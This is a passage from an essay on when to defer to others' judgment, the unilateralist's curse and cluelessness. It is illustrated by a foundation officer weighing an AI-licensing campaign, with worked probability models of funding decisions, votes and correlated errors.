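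### What a general opinion leaves out

The officer has more reason to trust her own judgment when her colleagues have considered a slightly different question. In the earlier licensing example, a colleague who puts the risk of losing control of AI at 6% will oppose the law, because he expects it to remove 0.6 points of that risk and add 1 point of risk from concentrated power. But suppose this bill expires after five years and gives small companies cheap permits, so that it adds only 0.4 points. It would then reduce the total risk by 0.2 points, by his own figures. If he has only thought about licensing in general, his objection is weak evidence against this bill.

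Lewis's advice that she show her colleagues her evidence works well here if they have time to read the bill. If a colleague reads it and still objects, his objection should count. If he skims the title and says he has always thought licensing was a bad idea, she has learned only his view of licensing in general.

People also drop the conditions from opinions when they pass them on. A campaign strategist might tell the foundation that a public campaign would fail if it began just before an election. A program officer then repeats this as a warning that campaigns are risky, without mentioning elections. Someone who hears only the warning would do better to ask the strategist than to defer to it. This is a reason to defer more carefully, but it doesn't justify preferring one's own view once the strategist has explained what she meant.

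There may also be no experts worth deferring to. One reader of an essay on deference argued that many of effective altruism's central claims depend on philosophy or on predictions about the distant future, and that most experts have little advantage over bright university students on such questions. If this is true of AI licensing, the officer has no clearly more reliable authority to consult. But she still has six imperfect assessments, including her own, and no obvious reason to think hers is the best.

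### How much work to do before deferring

In *Deference Culture in EA* (2022), Joey Savoie argues that general advice to defer more or less is unhelpful, because the right amount depends on how much you know and how much time you will spend on the question. Someone who has never looked under the hood of a car should trust the mechanic, but a hobbyist with thousands of hours of practice may know more than the mechanic about a rare engine part.

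Savoie describes two invented donors. John has read one book about effective altruism and is busy with another career, so he gives 10% to charities recommended by GiveWell. Savoie thinks this is exactly right. Sally has led a university group, works for an effective altruist organization and has spent several hundred hours on the subject. She knows of some promising projects that most people in the community have never heard of, and spends several dozen hours looking into a couple of them. She then divides her donation evenly among the community's main funds, because she assumes their full-time staff know better.

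Savoie considers this a loss. Sally could easily have been a professional grantmaker, and the funds may never notice the projects she found. The funds also disagree about which causes matter most, and she hasn't decided which of them she agrees with. He thinks she should defer on narrower questions, such as which of two similar malaria charities is better, but investigate questions that depend on her values herself. She can learn from GiveWell's research how to save lives cheaply, but it has less authority on how much extra income is worth as much as saving a life. To investigate, she would read the original arguments and their best critics, because asking the leader of a local group would be another way of deferring.

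Stefan Schubert, another effective altruist, replied that most people in the community still defer too little. Like Lewis, he opposes giving one's own beliefs special weight, and he thinks hardly anyone avoids doing so. He thinks newcomers who criticize a long-standing practice should ask whether its defenders have thought about it longer and noticed something the newcomers missed.

Savoie agreed with giving peers equal weight but argued that hours of thought are a poor measure of reliability. A research institute may hire people who already share its outlook, and outsiders often greatly overestimate how carefully anyone has compared the options. He also argued that unusual projects can be worth a high risk of failure. Experienced people had advised against Charity Entrepreneurship, which he helped found, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, yet both seemed enormously valuable when he wrote.

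He wrote this in June 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, and a jury later convicted its founder of fraud. Two projects are too few to show how often such advice is wrong, but one of them became a strong example for the other side. It also shows the danger of judging a risky project before its worst outcomes have had time to happen.

Some of this disagreement disappears if we separate what Sally believes from what she works on. Lewis accepts that it can be worth investigating a dissenting impression as if it were right, because the work might turn up something important. Sally can do this while still believing that the funds are probably right. The officer can do the same by paying for a study of the bill, since a study is much less likely to backfire than the campaign.

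### Marking what you take on trust

The officer can't investigate everything, but she can keep track of what she hasn't investigated. In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, Buck Shlegeris (2020) borrows a method from mathematicians who write proofs for a computer to check. In the programming language Lean, they can type "sorry" in place of a step they haven't proved. The computer accepts that step for now and checks the rest of the proof.

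Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, recommends treating arguments about doing good the same way. An early argument had persuaded him that superintelligent AI would matter enormously and that nobody knew how to give it a good goal, so research on the problem might be valuable. Years later he still agreed, but he saw that he'd had only a sketch of an argument and hadn't noticed the missing steps. For example, he had assumed that useful research was possible before anyone knew what kind of technology the AI would use.

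The officer might write her case for the campaign like this:

1. The campaign would make the bill more likely to pass. She has interviewed legislators about this.
2. The regulator would enforce the law. She has read about similar agencies.
3. Few companies would move abroad. Sorry: an economist told her so.
4. Slowing down the remaining companies would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Sorry: most people she respects believe it.

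She can still believe all four steps. But if the economist changes his mind, she now knows which part of her case is in doubt. If a colleague attacks the fourth step, she knows that her interviews with legislators don't answer the objection. People who don't keep such a list may repeat an argument where it doesn't apply, or hear a good objection without realizing that it should change their minds. Shlegeris once asked an AI safety researcher how his project would help if it went as well as possible, and the researcher said he hadn't really thought about it.

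A list like this can make a case look tidier than it is. If each of the four steps independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 66%. Shlegeris himself usually prefers weighing many separate arguments to relying on one long chain. The list also doesn't settle whether the officer should trust the economist, because someone who defers on three of the four steps can use it as well as someone who defers on none.

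### Averages that mislead

Some critics of modesty argue that people should rarely use all-things-considered beliefs to make decisions. They point out that people who disagree about whether a plan will work often also disagree about how much it would achieve. Suppose you think your plan has a 90% chance of earning $1,000, while the experts think it has a 10% chance of earning $100. If you average the probabilities and the payoffs separately, you get a 50% chance of $550, which is worth $275. But the plan is worth $900 on your view and $10 on theirs, which averages to $455. The first calculation undervalues the plan because it ignores that if you are right about the odds, you are probably right about the payoff too.

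The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that people should stop deferring. The second calculation still gives the experts' views half the weight, but it averages complete views instead of splitting them into parts first.

When people disagree about whether an action helps or harms, the same correction can also count against the dissenter. Suppose the officer thinks the campaign has an 80% chance of doing 12 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 2 units of harm. A colleague thinks it has a 20% chance of doing 12 units of good and an 80% chance of doing 18 units of harm. Averaging each number separately gives a 50% chance of 12 units of good and a 50% chance of 10 units of harm, for an expected effect of +1. But the expected effect is +9.2 on her complete view and −12 on his, for an average of −1.4. The results differ because, if he is right that the campaign will probably backfire,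 he is probably also right that it will backfire badly.

People who defy a consensus acquire skills and find out where they were wrong by trying things, a benefit that neither calculation includes. This is a good reason to start an unusual research project, but a weaker one for trying an unusual way of landing a passenger plane.

### Choosing the experts

Even an officer who always deferred to others would have to decide whom to defer to. Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems work, but many have never studied a licensing law. AI safety specialists have spent the most time studying how people might lose control of AI. Policy scholars know how regulators behave, and professional forecasters have practice assigning probabilities to events, though usually ones they can check within a few years.

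If the machine-learning researchers put the risk of losing control at 2% and the safety specialists put it at 30%, her choice of experts determines her answer, because the original bill's net effect switches between harm and benefit at 10%. Yudkowsky once asked a defender of modesty why he didn't believe in God, as most people do. The man replied, "Just no." If he may ignore most of humanity and listen only to scientists, a believer can apparently listen only to priests. A modest person can answer that we should choose experts by their training and record, before we look at their conclusions. That helps in medicine, but much less when four groups each have some relevant training and none has a record on the question.

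Agreement among AI safety specialists may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because people rarely devote their careers to a danger they don't believe in. Suppose 1,000 students hear the case for AI risk, and 200 find it convincing while 800 don't. If 10% of the convinced students and 0.5% of the others go into AI safety, the field will have 20 believers and 4 skeptics. About 83% of the specialists will then agree that the risk is serious, even if none of them has learned anything since first hearing the case. Agreement among machine-learning researchers has a similar problem, since people who think AI is dangerous may be reluctant to spend their careers building it.

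It helps to know how people came to their beliefs. Suppose half the population starts out giving some disaster a 30% chance of happening, and the other half starts at 50%. A researcher studies the question. She has a 10% chance of finding evidence that justifies raising her estimate by 20 percentage points, a 10% chance of finding evidence that justifies lowering it by the same amount, and an 80% chance of finding nothing useful. She then reports a 50% chance of disaster.

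A stranger can't tell whether she started at 30% and learned something that raised her estimate to 50%, or started at 50% and learned nothing. The second is eight times as likely, so he should raise his own estimate by only about 2 points. An old friend who remembers that she started at 30% should raise her own estimate by the full 20 points.

People who have followed a community for years may know how its members came to their views, which gives them a legitimate reason to trust it more than outsiders do on some questions and less on others. If members began with ordinary views about AI and changed their minds after studying it, longtime followers have evidence for the new views that the general public lacks. If members arrived with unusual views and kept them, their agreement mostly reflects who joined.

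Without such knowledge, favoring one's own community is hard to justify. Schubert thinks effective altruists' shared views are unusually well grounded, but admits this may be bias. Members can point to their use of forecasting and explicit probabilities, just as academics can point to peer review and conservatives to the wisdom of tradition. When Shlegeris wrote that effective altruists generally have better opinions the longer they have been involved, the AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that the opposite would be true on any issue the whole community had got wrong. Nobody inside would notice, because they would all share the mistake. Ngo also thought it odd to discuss deference as if only other effective altruists were worth deferring to.

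### Finding out who is a peer

Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, takes a position between Lewis and Yudkowsky. He thinks Yudkowsky expects institutions to be broken more often than they are, and should look harder for good reasons behind what they do. But he also thinks that people need a lot of information to decide who counts as a peer or a superior on a particular question, and that they often have to study the arguments to get it.

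In Shulman's example, physicists agree on the equations of quantum mechanics but disagree about whether the parts of the mathematics that we never observe describe something real. An outsider who finds one side convincing should read the other side and check whether its members claim to know something the outsider doesn't understand. Shulman thinks Yudkowsky did this. The main arguments were public, and no physicist claimed to have a crucial one that outsiders had missed. Some apparent opponents were only declining to say what was real, so there was less disagreement than a count of opinions would suggest. An outsider could also ask which habits of thought had worked well in earlier scientific disputes. Shulman sees no comparable effort behind some of Yudkowsky's other unorthodox views, such as those on nutrition.

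This makes the arguments useful even to someone who doesn't trust herself to settle the question. The officer may be able to tell that one colleague has answered the main objection to his view and another has never heard of it, even if she can't work out whether licensing would backfire. She risks rating anyone who disagrees with her as less reliable, deciding that she has no peers on the other side, and becoming more confident each time someone objects. She can limit this risk by deciding beforehand what a well-informed objection would have to address, and by holding her one supporter to the same standard.

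Suppose she does this and finds that two of the four objectors haven't read the bill. A third worries that companies will move abroad, and cites the same economist she had relied on for the opposite conclusion. The fourth once worked for a licensing agency and describes how the largest companies came to write its rules, a process she had known nothing about. She has good reason to discount the first two objections until the people who raised them read the bill. She should also call the economist, and she should take the former regulator's objection more seriously than she did when she saw it only as one of four.

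## The case for not acting alone when others object

Suppose the officer hears out the former regulator, calls the economist, and still thinks the licensing campaign would help. She could sign the grant, since she has listened to everyone and reached an honest view, or she could keep her view and leave the grant unsigned. A mistake does little harm while she only argues for the campaign in meetings, but if she funds it and it turns politicians against AI safety, everyone who works on the problem will suffer.

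In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg offer the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" for the second option. The unilateralist's curse is that when each member of a group can act alone, the group does harmful things too often, even if nobody in it is selfish or biased. Gregory Lewis wants the officer to move her beliefs toward her colleagues', but someone who follows the slogan can keep her own beliefs and still not act.

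### Why good intentions aren't enough

In the mid-nineteenth century, Australia had almost no wild rabbits, though many landowners could have introduced them. In 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, expecting them to do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Nobody knows how many other landowners had considered importing rabbits and decided against it, but Austin's decision alone was enough to cause the damage.

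Bostrom and colleagues use a simple model to show why this is likely. Suppose the licensing campaign's organizers send their proposal to five foundations that all want to reduce the same risk, each of which could pay for the whole campaign. The campaign's true value is −1, so nobody should fund it, but each foundation sees only its own estimate, which is the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent, average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

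A foundation funds the campaign if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error greater than +1. The chance of that is 16%, so each foundation has an 84% chance of correctly declining. The chance that all five decline is 0.84^5, or 42%, which leaves a 58% chance that at least one funds the campaign. With twenty foundations, that chance rises to 97%. In general, if each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly favoring an action, the chance that someone takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

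The twenty foundations are just as good at judging campaigns as the five. But the most optimistic foundation decides for everybody, and its estimate tends to be higher in a larger group. In this model, the highest of five estimates is on average 1.16 above the truth, and the highest of twenty is 1.87 above it.

Economists call the same problem in auctions the winner's curse. If several people bid for something that is worth the same to all of them, their average estimate may be accurate, but the person who overestimates its value the most tends to win and pay too much. The winner wastes their own money, whereas a foundation that makes this mistake harms a cause it shares with the others.

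People find it hard to account for what they could infer from winning. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports figures from a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman, in which buyers made offers to a seller who knew what an item was worth. In the version designed to produce the winner's curse, buyers bid 3.78 on average, when the best bid was about 3. In a version where overlooking the seller's knowledge didn't change the best bid, they bid 2.03 on average, almost exactly the optimal 2.

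### Votes and vetoes

If the five foundations held a majority vote, three of them would have to make the same mistake before the harmful campaign went ahead. The chance of that is about 3%. Giving each foundation a veto would be even safer, but then the most pessimistic one would decide for everybody.

If the campaign's true value is +1 instead, each foundation has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, so there is a 58% chance that at least one of the five vetoes it. The table shows how often the campaign goes ahead under each rule.

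| Who decides | True value −1 | True value +1 |
|---|---|---|
| One foundation | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five | 58% | over 99.9% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Bostrom and colleagues count wrongful vetoes as part of the unilateralist's curse. They mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Some of those vetoes reflect national interests, but others may reflect honest disagreement about what would promote peace.

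Economists had studied this trade-off decades earlier. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compared an organization in which either of two people can approve a project with one in which both must approve it. If each person approves a given project with probability *p*, the organization accepts it with probability *p*(2 − *p*) when either can approve and *p*² when both must. Suppose each person approves 80% of good projects and 25% of bad ones. The organization then accepts 96% of good projects and 44% of bad ones when either person can approve, and 64% of good projects and 6% of bad ones when both must.

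Neither rule is always better. If good and bad projects are equally common, requiring both people to agree is better once the harm from a bad project exceeds about 85% of the benefit from a good one. A funder who thinks a failed campaign could set the cause back by a decade has a reason to want more than a bare majority.

Effective altruists may already give objectors too much power. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, wrote that its members were generally too cautious. In MacAskill (2022), *EA and the current funding situation*, he called the problem the "bureaucrat's curse". He observed that when people ask for feedback on a plan and one person objects strongly, going ahead feels irresponsible even when they should do it. He recommended following the median view. Four out of six people object to the officer's campaign, so a vote would go against her. If only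 one objected, dropping the campaign out of caution would let the most pessimistic person at the foundation decide.

### Three ways to hold back

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people who act for the common good and could start or block something alone. Under it, each person should be less likely to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias if everyone did the same. They describe three ways to follow the principle, each suited to different circumstances.

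The simplest response to disagreement is to talk. The five foundations could share what they know about the campaign and may end up agreeing. But people can remain divided after long discussion, and sometimes they can't find one another or can't talk safely. In one of the paper's invented examples, scientists have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. They can't ask the public for advice without revealing the secret.

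Someone who can't talk to the others can still think about what their decisions would mean. If another foundation is going to pay for the campaign anyway, the officer's approval makes no difference. Her approval matters only if the other four decline, so she should ask how good the campaign is likely to be in that case. If they are as sensible as she is and have all turned it down, the campaign is probably worse than she thinks.

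This gives her a reason to act only on an estimate well above zero. To reduce the chance of funding the harmful campaign from 58% to 16%, each of the five foundations must require an estimate above roughly +0.8. Even with this higher bar, if the campaign's true value is +1, there is about a 99% chance that at least one of the five will fund it.

The best threshold for acting on an estimate depends on what kinds of proposals people usually see. Bostrom and colleagues calculate it for proposals whose true values average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. A person judging alone who estimates a value of 0.54 should expect a true value of only 0.27, because high estimates are partly luck. If a second person using the same threshold has declined to act, the expected value falls to zero.

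But *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* uses the scientists with the dangerous virus to raise a puzzle about what others' inaction means if they are reasoning in the same way. One scientist thinks publication would help, but she realizes that her view matters only if everyone else stays silent, which suggests they all think publication would do harm. So she stays silent too. If they all reason like this, however, everyone stays silent whatever they think, so she learns nothing from their silence and might as well publish.

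Each scientist who favors publishing can reduce the risk of releasing a harmful paper by publishing only some of the time. Suppose there are fifteen scientists, each has a 75% chance of being right, and publication is as likely to help as to harm. If they all act on their own opinions, a harmful paper comes out 99% of the time. Under the best stable strategy of this kind, each scientist who favors publishing does so about 15% of the time. A harmful paper then comes out 43% of the time, and a useful one stays secret 18% of the time. This is a big improvement, but consulting one another and following a majority vote is much better still, with either mistake happening less than 2% of the time.

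Most people don't seem to do even the private reasoning. In *It Only Takes One* (2024), Joshua Lewis, Carter Allen and colleagues reported eight experiments with 1,518 people, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges. Participants often went ahead when acting looked only slightly better than not acting, even though others might have known more. They usually acted too often, but they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which sometimes stopped them from doing things that looked worthwhile. Fear of blame made them more careful when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. An officer who feels nervous about signing alone may therefore already be partly correcting for the tendency to act too often, though not necessarily by the right amount.

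The third way is to let someone else decide. The five foundations could agree that only the one with the tallest director may fund the campaign. This would bring the chance of a mistake back to 16%, because only one foundation would be deciding. Bostrom and colleagues don't expect anyone to adopt that rule, so they suggest others. People could follow existing laws and customs where these prevent lone action, or hold a majority vote. If they can't communicate, each could act only if they think a majority would approve. People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, but this rule will still restrain optimists who know they are unusually optimistic.

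In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers. The moratorium held until they met at Asilomar, California, the following February and agreed on guidelines. Individual scientists could comply without believing that their own experiments were dangerous.

It can be hard to decide who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues mostly consider the people who are able to act, but this group may lean toward acting, since those who thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the means. They also discuss, but don't settle, whether to give a vote to everyone the action would affect and whether to deny one to anyone who plans to go ahead whatever the result.

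### What about the mavericks?

History seems to be full of people who did good by defying everyone around them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to the documents presumably opposed leaking them, so if he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) also considers Galileo. By the same reasoning, he apparently should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth orbits the Sun, which the draft acknowledges is embarrassing.

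They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures. It is also often hard to tell a success from a failure, as in the case of the physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 he realized that uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb, and he resolved to tell nobody. After war broke out he told colleagues, because he feared that Germany would build one, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

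Bostrom and colleagues also argue that the curse could have done good. If scholars used to defer too much to authority, a tendency to act rashly would have helped offset that bias. Removing the curse while people are still too deferential could then make things worse. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that this matters less in science today, where people win prizes for originality. Ellsberg might have won the imaginary vote if it had included the American public.

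David Hornbein thinks that granting these points concedes most of the argument. In *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* (2020), he argues that people still face strong pressures against acting alone. They want to fit in and stay loyal to their friends, and those who dissent can lose funding, promotion or worse. Finding a better way of doing things is also very difficult. Hornbein concludes that a general principle of conformity would slow progress almost everywhere. Where acting alone is dangerous, as with weapons technology, he thinks people already understand the harm, and well-meaning individuals are at most a small part of the problem. He thinks anyone who wants to stop a project should explain what damage it would do.

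That last demand is a good one. The officer's colleagues shouldn't be able to stop a campaign just by saying "unilateralist's curse", and the former regulator's account of how large companies came to write the rules is worth much more than the slogan. But Hornbein's examples are weaker than they look. Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, had opponents who didn't share their goals, so the model never implied that Schindler or Tubman should defer. Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, is a better example because other doctors also wanted their patients to live, but if he had been wrong, they could simply have stopped washing.

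Hornbein also cites successes without counting failures. Readers of his essay objected that more technologies now have global effects that are hard to undo. Others replied that every generation has thought its own inventions uniquely dangerous.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong accepts the model but thinks that society often protects itself. He describes a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Entrepreneurs likewise pursue many ideas that most people consider worthless. Most people are usually right, but society benefits from the exceptions.

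Armstrong thinks the curse matters most when no later check will catch a mistake. This can happen with rare disasters, which institutions have little practice at preventing, and with products that regulators ignore, such as leaded gasoline when companies introduced it in the 1920s. It can also happen with new technologies that spread before anyone writes rules for them. He put future AI in all three groups. The officer's campaign is a partial exception because legislators will debate the bill and can fix a bad clause before it becomes law, though they can't undo a public backlash against the people who proposed it.

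### Advocates for digital minds

Some people worry that future AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, and that humans might mistreat them. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* applies the argument to groups that want to prevent this. Imagine that ten such organizations must each decide whether to make the subject a national political issue now or wait until the science is better, and that each has a 90% chance of judging correctly. If waiting is better, the chance that all ten will wait is only 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one will act too early.

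The post recommends asking others to look for flaws in a plan. The chance of a premature campaign would fall to 26% if this raised each organization's accuracy from 90% to 97%, or if starting a campaign took two organizations instead of one. The post treats the two-organization case as a milder form of the same curse, since two mistaken groups can still overrule the other eight. The figures are invented, but they show that even very reliable organizations can't count on being right collectively when each can act alone.

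The danger is worse than in the basic model because people tend to overrate their own ideas, and because organizations that judge badly may also campaign badly. The first group to act is also likely to be one that underestimated the benefits of waiting. A group that wants to campaign sooner than everyone else should therefore consider a later date, even if it doesn't think campaigning is a mistake.

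Groups that disagree could also bargain. Suppose one wants to start an AI rights movement and another wants to lobby Congress, and each thinks the other's plan would ruin its own. If both would rather do quiet technical work than have the two campaigns run at once, they can agree to drop both campaigns without either group persuading the other.

*Digital minds governance* draws on interviews with 29 experts between February and April 2026. The experts generally preferred building institutions quietly and gradually to spreading loud public messages, and many warned that public advocacy could backfire. An organization planning a loud campaign therefore knows that many informed people would object, but it can't tell from the number of experts alone how many of them reached that opinion independently.

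### When everyone makes the same mistake

So far the five foundations have made independent errors. Suppose instead that they all rely on the same consultant's report, so that all of them will want to fund the harmful campaign if the report is wrong, and none will otherwise. The campaign is then no more likely to be funded with five foundations than with one, but requiring them to vote doesn't make funding any less likely.

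Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give a model that covers the cases in between. They built it for panels of language models, whose errors were substantially correlated even between different model families. Applied to the foundations, with a true value of −1, it gives these chances of the campaign going ahead:

| Correlation between judgments | Any one of five can act | Majority vote |
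|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 11% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

As the foundations' judgments become more alike, the curse weakens and the vote offers less protection. At a correlation of 0.5, even a very large number of voters would approve the harmful campaign about 8% of the time. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits the political scientist Krishna Ladha with an early version of this result, from 1992. The risk from lone action still rises as the group grows, but more slowly. With twenty foundations and a correlation of 0.5, someone funds the campaign about 65% of the time, compared with 97% if their errors are independent.

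The two dangers need different remedies. A vote or a higher bar helps when one person may have made an unusual mistake. When everyone may have made the same mistake, somebody has to check the consultant's report or look for evidence elsewhere, which requires people willing to doubt the group. One reader of Hornbein's essay summarized the combination as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." If the foundations discouraged dissent to prevent rash grants, they would weaken the vote that was supposed to protect them.

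The wrong remedy can keep good campaigns from being funded. In the earlier example, a bar of +0.8 barely reduced the chance of funding a good campaign because five foundations each had a separate chance of clearing it. If they all share one estimate, they have only one chance among them, and the bar lowers the probability that a campaign with a true value of +1 gets funded from 84% to about 57%. A community whose members all read the same few writers may need to be much less cautious about acting alone than the basic model suggests, and much more curious about whether those writers are right.

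### When the argument applies

The case for not acting alone applies only if the officer shares a goal with the people who object. If a colleague opposes the campaign because it would embarrass the foundation, his objection is weak evidence about whether the campaign would reduce the risk from AI. She should be slow to conclude that an objector has a different goal, though, because it is easy to think this of anyone who disagrees.

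The curse also applies only when several people can act independently. If twenty other foundations could have funded the campaign and none has, the curse gives the officer a strong reason to hold back. If she is the only person who could fund it, she cannot be the most optimistic of several potential funders, so the curse gives her no further reason to hold back, though her colleagues' objections may still show that she is wrong and the foundation may still have rules she ought to follow.

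Other people's inaction is evidence against a proposal only if they considered it. A foundation that never opened an email proposing a campaign, for example, has not judged the campaign harmful. In *The Unilateralist's Curse, An Explanation*, Aaron Scher advises would-be unilateralists to find out why others haven't acted. They may know about a danger, but they may also be busy or think someone else is better placed to do the job.

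Finally, the effects should be large and hard to reverse. The curse is much milder when an action can be undone, though Bostrom and colleagues point out that it doesn't disappear, because people can waste effort undoing reversible mistakes or fight over them indefinitely. Hornbein's case for acting alone is strongest where a failed experiment harms mainly the person who tried it. A study of the bill would risk little except money, but a national campaign could make AI safety a partisan issue, which may be impossible to reverse.

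## The case for suspending judgment

The advice so far assumes that the officer, her colleagues or all six of them together can estimate whether the licensing campaign would do more good than harm. Some philosophers doubt this. They think people may have no adequate basis for saying whether an action with large and lasting effects is good or bad overall, a condition they call cluelessness. If they are right about the campaign, the officer should suspend judgment about whether it would help or harm overall.

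### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

In 2016, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two forms of cluelessness about the consequences of our actions. The simpler form concerns unpredictable side effects. If you hold a door for a stranger, they get home a few seconds later, which may change when they conceive a child and therefore which child is born. Centuries later, the world may contain entirely different people, including different tyrants. But you have no more reason to expect an extra tyrant from holding the door than from letting it close, so you can ignore both possibilities.

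In the complex form, you have specific reasons on both sides and don't know how to weigh them. Bed nets save children from malaria, but they also change how many people live in a region, which affects its economy, politics and wildlife for generations. Some of those effects are probably good and others bad, and they aren't symmetric, so you can't assume they cancel out. Karnofsky said in the 80,000 Hours interview that if you judge even bed nets by their effects on all future generations, the chance that they help is very close to 50%.

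The officer has heard good arguments both that the licensing campaign would help and that it would backfire, so the campaign belongs in the same category as the bed nets.

### A range of probabilities

Suppose the campaign will do either 10 units of good or 10 units of harm. Depending on how she weighs the evidence, the officer can reasonably put the chance of helping as low as 35% or as high as 65%, and she has no grounds for choosing a figure in between. At 35%, the expected value is (0.35 × 10) − (0.65 × 10) = −3. At 65%, it is +3.

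A common rule for such cases, maximality, is that one action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range. By this rule, the officer has no reason to prefer funding the campaign to refusing it, or the reverse.

This is different from indifference. If she put the chance at exactly 50%, the expected value would be zero, and a donor's promise of an extra 0.5 units of good would make funding the better choice. With a range of probabilities, the same promise moves the expected value to between −2.5 and +3.5, and she still can't decide.

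A wide range doesn't always prevent an answer. If the possible good were 20 units and the possible harm still 10, the expected value would run from +0.5 to +9.5. The officer should then fund the campaign whichever probability in the range is right.

### Effects nobody has thought of

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni makes the most developed argument for wide ranges in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025). Unawareness means that we have thought of many of an action's possible effects only vaguely or not at all. DiGiovanni writes for impartial altruists, who care equally about everyone's welfare, wherever and whenever they live. By that standard, the officer has to consider how the campaign might affect civilization over billions of years.

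Even the possibilities she can name are vague. "AI takes over" could mean that AI turns everything within reach into paperclips, or that it leaves humans 1% of the universe it colonizes. She also can't assume that the effects she hasn't imagined resemble the ones she knows about, because the known ones aren't a random sample. People who like to act tend to notice reasons for acting, and nervous people tend to notice dangers. DiGiovanni also mentions that information cascades among effective altruists and rationalists affect which considerations they hear about. The officer doesn't know which way these influences have biased her list, so she can't correct for the bias.

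His main example is work on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing damage even if they have bad goals. In one calculation, the work changes the chances of four long-run outcomes, whose value he measures in arbitrary units.

| Who or what shapes the future | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AI that has disempowered humans | −2 percentage points | 0.7 |
| Fairly benevolent humans | +1 point | 2.0 |
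| Fairly malevolent humans | +0.1 points | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 |

The total effect is (−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2) + (0.001 × −0.2) = +0.0058, so the work helps. But DiGiovanni thinks the value of a future under benevolent humans could be as low as 0.2 rather than 2, since they might settle on their values with less reflection than an AI would. The total would then be −0.0122, and the work would do harm.

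Whether the work helps or harms can also depend on the probabilities, even when the values stay the same. In another calculation, the work makes an AI takeover 0.2 percentage points less likely. The work helps if all of that probability goes to benevolent humans, but it does harm if four-fifths goes to "anything else", which could include a devastating war.

DiGiovanni says he made the numbers up, and that nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. The calculations show what follows if the ranges are this wide, but Greaves herself doesn't accept that they are. In a 2021 paper, she and MacAskill wrote that no reasonable range would include an expected benefit of only 0.001 lives saved per $100 spent on AI risk work. DiGiovanni replies that they greatly underestimate how badly such work could backfire.

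Whether to suspend judgment depends largely on the goal. Wiblin suggested to Karnofsky that some AI safety work might have a 60% chance of looking beneficial in 20 to 50 years, even if its chance of being beneficial over a billion years was close to 50%. Karnofsky mostly agreed that odds like 60% are more reasonable for smaller goals. If the foundation only wants to prevent an AI catastrophe in the next thirty years, the officer doesn't need to know whether humans or AIs would make better use of distant galaxies. She still has to work out whether companies would move abroad, but people can investigate that.

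### Whether averaging solves the problem

The officer could also take Gregory Lewis's advice and average the experts' opinions. Suppose one expert puts the chance of helping at 35% and another at 65%. If she gives the second expert 51% of the weight, the average is 50.3% and the campaign's expected value is +0.06. With 49%, the expected value is −0.06. Whether it is positive or negative therefore depends on a small difference in weight that she couldn't defend. DiGiovanni objects to averaging because it restores the arbitrary precision that the range was meant to avoid. An average also can't include an effect that none of the experts has thought of.

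She can still learn from the experts. If the former regulator's evidence about how large companies write the rules convinces her that the chance of helping is between 20% and 45%, the expected value runs from −6 to −1, and she should refuse the grant. Averaging the experts' opinions can't move the whole range to one side of zero, as this evidence does, unless she has some reason to trust the weights.

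But the ends of the range may be arbitrary too. If the officer had set the lower end at 51% instead of 35%, maximality would favor funding the campaign, and she may not be able to defend either figure.

### Karnofsky's small edge

Karnofsky thinks the odds are close to even but doesn't suspend judgment. Wiblin asked him whether the chance that an AI safety project helps is more like 60% or 51%. Karnofsky said it is below 51% for the enormous goals that attract most people to the field. He thought the figure gets closer to "50+ε%", where ε is a tiny positive amount, as people learn more about obscure considerations.

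*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* opens with the claim that Karnofsky sees a 49% chance that he is making things worse. This is a paraphrase, according to a footnote, but he gave no such figure in the exchange it cites, and the paraphrase makes a loose remark about a shrinking edge sound like an estimate. He did say that his overall impact might be negative. He also called AI probably the most important thing to work on, but not by orders of magnitude, because it is so uncertain whether that work helps or harms.

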